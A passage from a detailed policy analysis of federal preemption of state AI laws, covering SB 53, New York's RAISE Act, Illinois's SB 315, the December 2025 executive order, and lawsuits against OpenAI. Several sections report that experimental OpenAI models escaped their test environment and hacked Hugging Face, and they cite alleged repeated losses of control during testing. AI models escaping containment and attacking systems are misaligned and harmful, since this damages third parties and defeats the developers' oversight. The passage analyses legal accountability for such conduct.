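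The dispute has continued. In 2011 the OCC removed the broadest phrase from its rule, but said it had found no earlier decision that relied on that phrase alone. In December 2025 it proposed to override state laws on escrow accounts, in which mortgage lenders hold borrowers' money for taxes and insurance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Unveils Aggressive State Banking Law Preemption Moves* (2026) says the proposals may not survive in court. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors objected that the OCC had used the same strategy "to disastrous effect" before 2008.

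### Junk email

By late 2003, 38 states had passed laws on unsolicited commercial email. California's legislature estimated that spam made up about 40% of American email, and had just replaced its mild 1998 law with the strictest in the country. From 1 January 2004, the new law would have required advertisers to have a person's consent, or an existing business relationship, before emailing an advertisement.

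Marketers lobbied Congress to act before California's anti-spam law was due to start on 1 January 2004, according to Archie (2003) in *Spam Gets Canned Federal Anti-Spam Law to Take Effect January 1*. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December 2003, and it took effect on the day California's law was due to start, so the state's consent rule never operated. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes* attributes the industry's support for the act to its preemption of state laws, particularly California's.

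Congress replaced state spam rules with federal ones that were weaker than California's. A company could email anyone until that person opted out, but it had to offer a way to opt out and identify its message as an advertisement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Passes Antispam Legislation* (2003) lists criminal and civil penalties, and internet providers gained a right to sue. This was an improvement for people in states with no spam law, but Californians lost the right not to receive the first message.

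It is hard to tell how much spam the weaker rule let through. Many spammers ignored the law, and email providers improved their filters, so comparing the volume of spam before and after 2004 would be little help in judging the two rules.

In the CAN-SPAM Act, Congress let states keep laws against "falsity or deception" in commercial email, and judges disagreed for years about what this covered. In May 2009, the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Expansive Preemption of State Anti-Spam Laws Is Curtailed* reported that a slight majority of decisions had gone against the states. A month earlier, a federal court had let claims under California's law on deceptive email go ahead (Orrick, 2009). More than twenty years after the act, Nike was still arguing that the act overrode a Washington law on misleading subject lines, but the court disagreed, according to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Upholds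 Washington State Commercial Electronic Mail Act Against CAN-SPAM Preemption*. The exceptions in the AI proposals are at least as vague, so courts could easily spend as long interpreting them.

### Airlines, and the limits of comparison

Three selected cases cannot show what preemption usually does, and its supporters could select others. Airline deregulation is probably their best example. Before 1978, a federal board controlled fares between states, while California and Texas regulated flights within their borders. Fares on flights within those two states were often much lower, which helped persuade Congress to end both federal and state fare controls. Average fares fell over the following decades, adjusted for inflation, and economists generally attribute much of the drop to deregulation.

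Competition could replace the fare rules because passengers can easily compare fares. But many state AI laws deal with hidden risks, similar to poor engine maintenance, which passengers cannot compare between airlines. Opponents of the moratorium prefer the Clean Air Act as a model. The Center for American Progress cites it because it sets a federal minimum and lets states adopt stronger protections.

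Banking is also an imperfect comparison because the OCC already supervised national banks and could punish them when it displaced state lending laws. In 2000 it had made one bank, Providian, pay its customers more than $300 million. AI developers have no federal regulator with comparable powers. If lending became riskier even under the OCC, a ban on state AI laws might do more damage.

There is also reason to expect less damage from a ban on state AI laws. State lending laws were holding back a product that lenders already knew was profitable, so lifting them had a quick and measurable effect. Many state AI laws were new or not yet in force in 2025, and some mostly required companies to disclose things, so removing them might have changed companies' behaviour only a little at first. Even a large effect could have been hard to detect, because nobody has a measure of harm from AI as clear as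 a missed mortgage payment.

### Temporary bans and weak replacements

The history of the internet tax ban is a reason to doubt that an expiry date would make a ban on state AI laws temporary. Lori Trahan's office defended the three-year limit in her 2026 draft as a way to keep Congress engaged. Expiry dates did make Congress revisit the internet tax ban, but it extended the ban each time, often in a spending bill it had to pass anyway. Companies that had benefited from three years without state AI laws would have good reason to ask for an extension too.

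A ban on state AI laws might still be harder to renew than the ban on internet taxes, which is only one precedent. Few voters wanted a tax on their internet connection, but many want protection from deepfakes and scams. A serious AI accident during the ban could also turn Congress against it.

The bank rule and CAN-SPAM are more relevant to the gap claim. In both cases, federal officials or legislators replaced state protections with weaker federal ones, rather than leaving none. These cases support a milder version of the opponents' warning. A weak replacement isn't inevitable, since the FRONTIER Act would impose duties on developers that are in some ways stronger than the states' own. But Congress restored part of the states' power over national banks only after six years and a financial crisis, and it has never adopted California's consent rule for email.

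## Whether frontier AI would have been left without binding rules

When the Senate voted on 1 July 2025, no state yet had a frontier AI law in force for the moratorium to block. Neither side emphasized this. Opponents mostly wanted to save laws on issues like deepfakes and hiring, and supporters mostly complained about bills that had not passed.

The claim that frontier AI developers would face no binding rules therefore depended on what the states did next. By December 2026 three states had passed frontier laws, though only California's was in force. Several states had also sued or investigated OpenAI under much older laws, which the ban might not have affected.

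### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) expected SB 53 to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country.

*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a short report when releasing it, covering things like its intended uses. It also prohibits them from making false or misleading statements about the model's catastrophic risks.

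Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must summarise their risk assessments in the report on each new model, and regularly tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from models they use internally. That last duty is unusual, because most AI laws apply only once a company offers a product to others.

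The law covers only very large harms. It defines catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage thresholds as the Obernolte–Trahan draft. The model must also have committed one of a few listed acts, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping its developer's control.

SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety for models. Developers decide for themselves which capabilities would be dangerous and what to do about them. They can also weaken their frameworks later, as long as they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to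 pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

SB 53 still changed developers' legal position. California's legislature noted in the bill that the major companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently. In 2025, a company that ignored its own framework risked at most a lawsuit for deceiving people. Since January 2026, it has also risked a fine under SB 53. The law also protects whistleblowers who disclose violations or catastrophic dangers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

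California's Office of Emergency Services can also accept a federal standard for reporting safety incidents in place of the state's own, provided the federal one is at least as strict. The standard can be a guidance document, which would not normally be binding, but a developer that chose to follow it and then failed to would be breaking California law. New York has a similar arrangement, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

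### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was much stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have let the state seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and required developers to publish their safety plans before releasing a model. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed replacing it entirely. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a stalemate that ended when legislative leaders got her to strengthen her version somewhat.

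Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's executive order, on the understanding that legislators would amend it the next year. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines by 90%. They also replaced a threshold based on computing costs with one of $500 million in revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents remained. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

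Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act resembles the other two states' laws and applies to developers above the same revenue threshold, but it also requires an independent audit every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the maximum fines are the same as New York's, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits required from 1 January 2028.

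The auditors will check whether a company has followed its own framework, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass easily. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but negotiators removed it before the act became final. The Illinois act also reserves AI regulation to the state and overrides local rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Republicans in Congress wanted to override state rules in roughly the same way.

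These laws affect people well beyond the three states. Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois, cites lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a large developer can hardly avoid all three. A developer also has little reason to write a separate safety framework for each state, and people anywhere can read the one it publishes. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), calls the result "essentially a national framework". In early December 2026 that was still mostly a forecast, because two of the three laws had not taken effect.

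### A cyberattack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. Supporters of frontier laws had warned about this kind of event, and SB 53 had been in force for more than six months by then.

But SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", which generally means one that has injured or killed someone or caused catastrophic harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the attack below this threshold. Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the public would not have seen it, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's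 public records law.

KQED probably goes too far in adding that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running at the time. The exclusion appears only in the part of the definition about models that deceive their developer, and it applies to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it. But an incident of this type must also involve "materially increased catastrophic risk", so OpenAI could have relied on that requirement instead.

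State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill's duty of reasonable care might have made a difference, because SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe the care they take. But SB 1047, like SB 53, was about catastrophes, and an attack on one company might not have counted as one.

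The incident exposed a serious weakness in SB 53's reporting rule, but California may still have grounds to use the law against OpenAI. The law requires large developers to have and follow a framework that covers the risk of models getting around oversight during internal use. If OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, it broke the law whether or not anyone was hurt.

### California's suit against OpenAI

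California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or oversight and misled the public about how well it controlled them. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had left the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

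Bonta says OpenAI has released little about those other incidents. He accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this as a central part of the case.

Bonta is seeking civil penalties, court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, and any profits the company made from the practices he considers dangerous, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since July, published technical and independent reports, and cooperated with Bonta's office.

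The title page of the complaint cites two California laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Neither the title page nor the introduction mentions SB 53. A public nuisance is an activity that interferes with the health, safety or rights of a whole community, such as polluting a river. The Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practice, and Bonta's office had already advised AI companies, in *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, that the law applied to them.

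Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, the state can use it to sue over breaches of other statutes. Bonta could add a violation of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, without basing the whole case on it. The claims on the title page do not depend on SB 53, so he can argue that OpenAI deceived people and endangered the public even if it met every requirement of that law.

### Whether the moratorium would have stopped the suit

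Bonta's suit relied on laws that apply to every business, so it helps show how much the moratorium would have left in place. Without an exception for such laws, OpenAI would have had a good argument for dismissal. In *American Airlines v. Wolens*, a 1995 case about frequent-flyer miles, the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on state airline regulation barred passengers from suing under Illinois's consumer fraud law, although that law applied to all companies. A ban on regulating AI models could have had a similar effect, though its wording was somewhat narrower.

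The House bill's exception for general law would probably have allowed the suit to proceed. It protected state laws that treated AI the same as other systems with comparable functions. The deception claim easily meets this condition, because any company that lies about the safety of its products can face the same claim. The nuisance claim probably meets it too. If a security firm had let an ordinary hacking program escape from its laboratory, California could have sued on the same grounds. Bonta made this argument when he announced the case, saying that the rule was the same for a car or a toy: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (quoted in Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026)).

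OpenAI would have had a better chance of resisting some of the remedies. A court order that told OpenAI how to isolate and monitor its models during testing would have to be written for AI, so it would look more like AI regulation than a fine for misleading the public would, since any company can be fined for that. California could have answered that judges always fit their orders to the defendant's business. But a cautious judge might have ordered less than Bonta wanted, and any part of the case that depended on SB 53 would have failed.

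The Blackburn–Cruz compromise would have given OpenAI a stronger argument, because it applied a burden test to general laws. Pusateri's complaint that California is singling out one company could easily have become a claim of disproportionate burden. California could have avoided the test by refusing the broadband money.

### How well general law covers frontier developers

Other states besides California also turned to general law. In August 2026, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Their letter, quoted by City & State PA (2026), said OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, "including consumer protection and data-privacy statutes". Three weeks later, Alabama's attorney general, Steve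 Marshall, announced a subpoena to the company.

At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide, according to Boone. Florida's suit of 1 June 2026 has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida is seeking damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Private plaintiffs, including the family of a man killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University, are also suing OpenAI under product liability law, the National Law Review reports.

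None of these suits relies on a frontier law, and the House moratorium would probably have let most of them proceed, so they are good evidence against the claim that AI companies would have faced no rules at all. Iowa, Alabama and Florida, which have Republican attorneys general, no frontier laws and little interest in passing them, were also prepared to use general law against a frontier developer.

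General law has two serious weaknesses as a way of controlling catastrophic risk. First, it usually applies after something has gone wrong. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to be careful, but a weaker one if the harm could be more than any company could pay for. Second, general law depends on the state finding out what happened. OpenAI's disclosure and Hugging Face's investigation made the July attack public. If Bonta is right about the 80 other losses of control, most of them would probably have remained unknown without his investigation, which began only because of that attack.

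This supports the civil society groups' argument that general law is hard to use without transparency rules. But SB 53 did not make the incidents public either, because its reporting rule is so narrow. California would have needed a stronger frontier law to solve this problem.

Bonta also had an agreement with OpenAI, whose 2025 restructuring he approved in return for binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The moratorium would probably not have affected this agreement, since in the frequent-flyer case the Supreme Court let passengers sue American Airlines for breach of contract because the airline had taken on those obligations itself. But the agreement binds only OpenAI, and Bonta could get it only because the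 company needed his approval, which gave him leverage he lacks over most of its rivals.

### What the federal government required

The moratorium would have left federal law unchanged, but little of that law dealt with frontier developers. Most of what the Trump administration added in 2026 was voluntary.

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

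If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the accord is voluntary, and a company would break no law by missing a deadline or leaving. It could get into legal trouble if it falsely told the public that it was keeping its commitments, since that might be a deceptive business practice. The White House's programme for testing models is also voluntary.

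The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has binding powers. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

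The FTC is relying on its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. Anthropic has said the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models. But the FTC has not set any safety rules for frontier models. It can punish a developer for misleading customers about a risk, though it would have a harder time punishing one that was open about taking the risk. Its priorities can also change with its leadership.

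Federal criminal law covers hacking but does not fit the July attack well. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out such an intrusion on purpose, it would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law generally punishes intentional computer break-ins. OpenAI had not told its models to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would have trouble proving that anyone at the company intended it.

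The European Union's AI Act also imposes safety duties on companies that offer the most capable models in Europe, and Congress cannot displace it.

### What a ban would have removed

The House moratorium would have made all three state frontier laws unenforceable. The laws apply specifically to AI models, require companies to produce documents about those models, and carry civil fines, so they would not have qualified for the moratorium's exceptions for general laws and criminal penalties.

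It is less clear how much developers would have gained from this. In 2026 they would have escaped only SB 53, which mostly requires large companies to do what they were already doing and did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Because AI changes so quickly, a ten-year ban on state laws would have done most of its damage in its later years. It would have mattered more from 2027, when developers face a 72-hour deadline in New York, and from 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. It would also have blocked any stronger laws that states pass in response to incidents like the one in July.

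The claim that frontier AI would have been left without binding rules is much weaker when applied to the version before the Senate on 1 July 2025. That version would probably have removed far fewer state rules, because states could avoid it by refusing the new broadband money. California, New York and Illinois were willing to pass frontier laws despite threats from Washington, so they would very likely have refused the money.

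The claim that frontier AI would have been left without binding rules is right about rules written specifically for frontier AI. With the House ban in force, no American law would have required a developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risk or to let an outside auditor check it. The claim is wrong if it means no binding rules of any kind, because some binding law would still have applied to developers even under the House ban. The table shows which rules applied to frontier developers in early December 2026 and how the House ban would have affected them.

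| Instrument | Force in early December 2026 | Would it have survived the House moratorium? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | binding since 1 January 2026 | no |
| New York's RAISE Act | binding from 1 January 2027 | no |
| Illinois's SB 315 | binding from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | no |
| State consumer protection and public nuisance law | binding, but courts have yet to rule in the suits against OpenAI | probably, though court orders on how to test models are less certain |
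| Negligence and product liability law | binding | probably |
| California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI | binding on OpenAI only | probably |
| Federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices | binding; FTC investigation under way | yes |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | binding, but mainly covers intentional hacking | yes |
| White House Accord | voluntary | yes |
| Federal testing of models | voluntary | yes |
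| EU AI Act | binding on models offered in the EU | yes |

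## What the December 2025 executive order could do and what it did

After two attempts to get a ban on state AI laws through Congress failed, Trump tried to weaken those laws with the powers he already had. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he told federal agencies to sue states, withhold grants from them and argue that existing federal law overrides some of their rules. He complained that 50 sets of rules are hard on start-ups, that some states force "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulate companies beyond their borders.

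A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 criticised SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. Trump removed both passages from the final order, which singled out only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock thought this made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target SB 53.

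| Instrument | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | missed; apparently still unpublished |
| Conditions on BEAD money | 11 March 2026 | missed; states still waiting in the autumn |
| Conditions on other grants | none | unclear |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | proposed on 1 July; apparently not final |
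| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | deadline not yet triggered |
| Recommendation to Congress | none | four-page framework in March 2026 |

### The Task Force and the dormant Commerce Clause

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Justice Department did so one day before the deadline. The law firm Baker Botts notes that creating the Task Force displaced no state law, and describes a process in which the Commerce Department must first identify a law and refer it. But the order tells the Task Force to consider Commerce's list only "if appropriate", so the Justice Department could sue without one.

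The first legal ground in the order is that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court has long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not obstruct it, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, appeals to opponents of state AI laws because it lets them challenge those laws without the federal statute they lack.

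The doctrine is mainly a defence against protectionism. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pigs lived in other states, but the Court rejected the challenge. Bullock reads the decision as generally allowing a state law unless the state meant to favour its own businesses over outsiders. State AI laws rarely favour local businesses. California's frontier law, for example, falls most heavily on companies based in California, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

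Critics of state AI laws therefore rely on an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that case, courts can strike down even an impartial law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used this test in September 2025 to argue that bills like New York's RAISE Act would cost a lot and probably make nobody safer.

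Bullock thinks courts would reject that argument. Arizona lost the *Pike* case because it had required a grower to pack cantaloupes inside the state only to improve the reputation of Arizona fruit. The Court said the law did not concern safety, an area in which it has traditionally left more to the states. Whether the RAISE Act will make people safer is a policy question that New York's legislators have already answered. Bullock accepts that a state could still lose if, for example, it exempted local developers from rules it imposed on everyone else.

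The second ground is that existing federal regulations preempt some state laws. This argument would be sound if such regulations existed, but few federal rules deal with AI. Bullock adds that a company facing high costs under a preempted law could sue without the government's help, and that as of December 2025 he knew of no such suit against the best-known state AI laws.

Trump also allowed challenges to any law that was "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment. That turned out to be the most useful of the three grounds. The Justice Department has asked a court to strike down a state AI law in only one case, the suit against Colorado. It argued that the state was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and made no argument about interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

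### The list of "onerous" laws

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws and identify the "onerous" ones. At a minimum, he had to name laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

The second category rests on the theory that a state compels speech when it tells a developer what its model may produce or what to publish about that model. The law firm Manatt expected the Task Force to use this argument against both Colorado's law and SB 53. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* described the administration's legal theories as "powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in application". Courts often let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, but they are more suspicious when a company has to take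 a position on a controversial subject. A report on a safety incident looks more like a disclosure of plain facts, while a duty to describe a model's catastrophic risks could be harder to classify.

Commerce's list matters because Trump tied other parts of the order to it, though the list would not make any state law unenforceable. A state with a law on the list was supposed to lose access to some broadband money, and the FCC's time limit for acting would start only once Commerce had named the laws.

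Commerce missed its 11 March deadline. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 24 April) reported that the department had not completed or announced the evaluation and that its spokespeople did not respond to questions. Jenner & Block also found no public list after the Justice Department moved against Colorado that day. Several websites claim that Commerce published the list on time, but no official copy seems to have appeared.

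The delay has plausible explanations. Axios described the assignments as difficult to complete on a short timetable because the agencies had to produce novel policies that would survive in court. Naming specific state laws could also have been politically awkward, since a long list would probably have included laws from Republican states and a short one would have implied that other states' laws were safe.

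### Conditions on broadband money

The order gave Lutnick the same 90 days to set conditions for the BEAD money left over after NTIA's changes to the programme. States with "onerous" AI laws were to be ineligible for these non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The leftover $21 billion averaged $375 million for each state and territory. Bullock thought the threats to grants had more potential to affect state AI legislation than anything else in the order.

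Trump's threat also went further than the last Senate version of the moratorium. A state could have avoided that moratorium by refusing new money, but under the order it could lose money that Congress had already set aside for it in 2021.

Congress can often use grants to get states to do things it cannot order them to do. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed it to withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The condition was clear and related to road safety, and the sum was fairly small. But in 2012 the Court held that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid funding for refusing to expand the programme, because that left states with no real choice.

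Congress also never enacted the BEAD condition. It gave each state a share under a formula and did not clearly authorise NTIA to withhold that share over unrelated policies. Trump tried to supply a connection by telling NTIA to explain how "fragmented" AI regulation threatens broadband construction. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, since a law requiring transparency from AI developers has little effect on anyone laying cable.

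States have already won a similar case. In 2025 the Department of Transportation required states to help enforce federal immigration law as a condition of its grants. A federal court in Rhode Island ruled that November that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily and violated constitutional limits on conditional spending.

A BEAD case would be harder to win. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law states usually cite when they accuse an agency of acting arbitrarily. In suits brought under the BEAD statute, courts can overturn a decision only for something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that this limit does not apply to claims that NTIA exceeded its authority, but Bullock describes this as a narrow exception. A state that eventually won might still wait years for its money, so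 the threat could put pressure on states even if it were unlawful.

NTIA has repeatedly postponed the decision. On 6 March, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026), the agency put off its guidance on how states could spend the money and which states might be ineligible. It said it needed time to review comments. Lutnick told senators on 22 April that he hoped to finish within two months.

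In an 11 June letter (Office of Rep. McClain Delaney, 2026), lawmakers called the delay unlawful because the BEAD statute requires NTIA to approve a single final proposal covering both deployment and non-deployment money. Later that month, NTIA head Arielle Roth promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

On 3 September, NTIA announced a new round of construction funding for places that earlier rounds had missed. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that the agency left "other uses" of the money to later guidance. Those are the uses from which the order would exclude states with onerous AI laws. States were still waiting for an explanation at the end of September, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). A week later, NTIA was still working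 out which places qualified for the construction round, according to *NTIA Still Finalizing Eligible Locations for New BEAD Round* (Neenan, 2026).

So far, the administration has held back the leftover money from every state rather than taking it from states with AI laws. The delay has hurt states whether or not they regulate AI. Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, wanted to use leftover money for farm technology. NTIA had approved every state's main construction plan, including California's and New York's, although California's and Illinois's still needed approval from another Commerce agency in early September.

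### Other federal grants

Trump also told every agency to review its discretionary grants, which officials have some freedom to award or refuse. Agencies were to consider giving them only to states without conflicting AI laws. A state that already had such a law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the grant.

In principle, this covers much more money than BEAD. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and Bullock estimates that more than a quarter of it is discretionary. But Congress created each grant for its own purpose, almost certainly without considering AI laws, so Bullock expects most of the money to be safe. An agency would have its best chance with a grant that Congress left largely to its judgment or that has a real connection to technology policy.

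Trump set no deadline for the review, so it is difficult to tell whether agencies have ignored it or are working on it slowly.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission was supposed to explain by 11 March when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". It published a proposed statement on 1 July, nearly four months late, by a vote of 2–0. Much of the statement is about companies, and according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC would pursue those that distort a system's answers to serve undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, instead of giving users what they asked for or could reasonably expect.

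Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will repay, and the model gives one racial group lower scores. If a state law makes the developer adjust the scores, the FTC could argue that the bank is getting a less accurate product than it expects. On this argument, selling that product would be deceptive under federal law, so federal law would override the state law that required it. The FTC (2026) named Colorado's act as an example and said such a law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with the federal scheme.

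The argument is weakest where it treats altering an output as deceiving someone. A developer could tell the bank about the adjustment. Nobody would then be misled, and the developer could obey both laws, unlike the grocer in the Supreme Court's avocado example. Bullock also points out that Colorado's act banned only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, so the act could force a developer to change a truthful answer only if some other valid law already prohibited the result.

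A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself. The FTC and companies can cite the statement in later cases, but a court would have to find that the state law conflicts with the FTC Act itself. Bullock knew of no case in which the FTC had used its power over deception to override a state civil rights or consumer protection law. The Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely* makes an argument based only on federal policy even less likely to succeed.

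Digital rights groups objected in the consultation on the statement. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, argued that the FTC had not shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone. EFF (2026), an online civil liberties group, objected that the FTC would judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. That would raise a First Amendment problem of its own, even as the administration accuses states of compelling speech.

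Comments on the proposal closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. By the time the FTC published the proposal, Colorado had already replaced the act that served as its main example. Moriarty (2026) criticized the proposal in Tech Policy Press under a headline saying that it "lacks conviction".

### The FCC and a national disclosure standard

Trump told Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Such a standard would preempt conflicting state laws, probably including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The proceeding is separate from the telecommunications inquiry that drew comments from 23 attorneys general in December 2025.

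FCC preemption could have done more damage to state frontier laws than any of the order's other instruments, but it also has the weakest legal basis. The Communications Act gives the FCC power over telecommunications services, and AI is not one merely because people reach it over a network. Carr had said the commission was "taking a look" at whether the act could be used to preempt state AI laws.

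Courts have also become less receptive to such arguments. They stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, and they expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. Even some supporters of preemption have given up on the FCC. Bullock quotes one of them, the lawyer Lawrence Spiwak, who studied the question at length and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

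The FCC has not technically missed a deadline. Carr has 90 days to start once Commerce publishes its list, and Lutnick has not published it.

### Colorado's law and the lawsuit against it

Colorado began trying to change its AI act well before Trump's order. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had doubts about the act, SB 24-205, when he signed it in May 2024. Bullock writes that Polis later supported broad federal preemption because it would get rid of the act. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025, after failing to agree on how to amend it, legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026.

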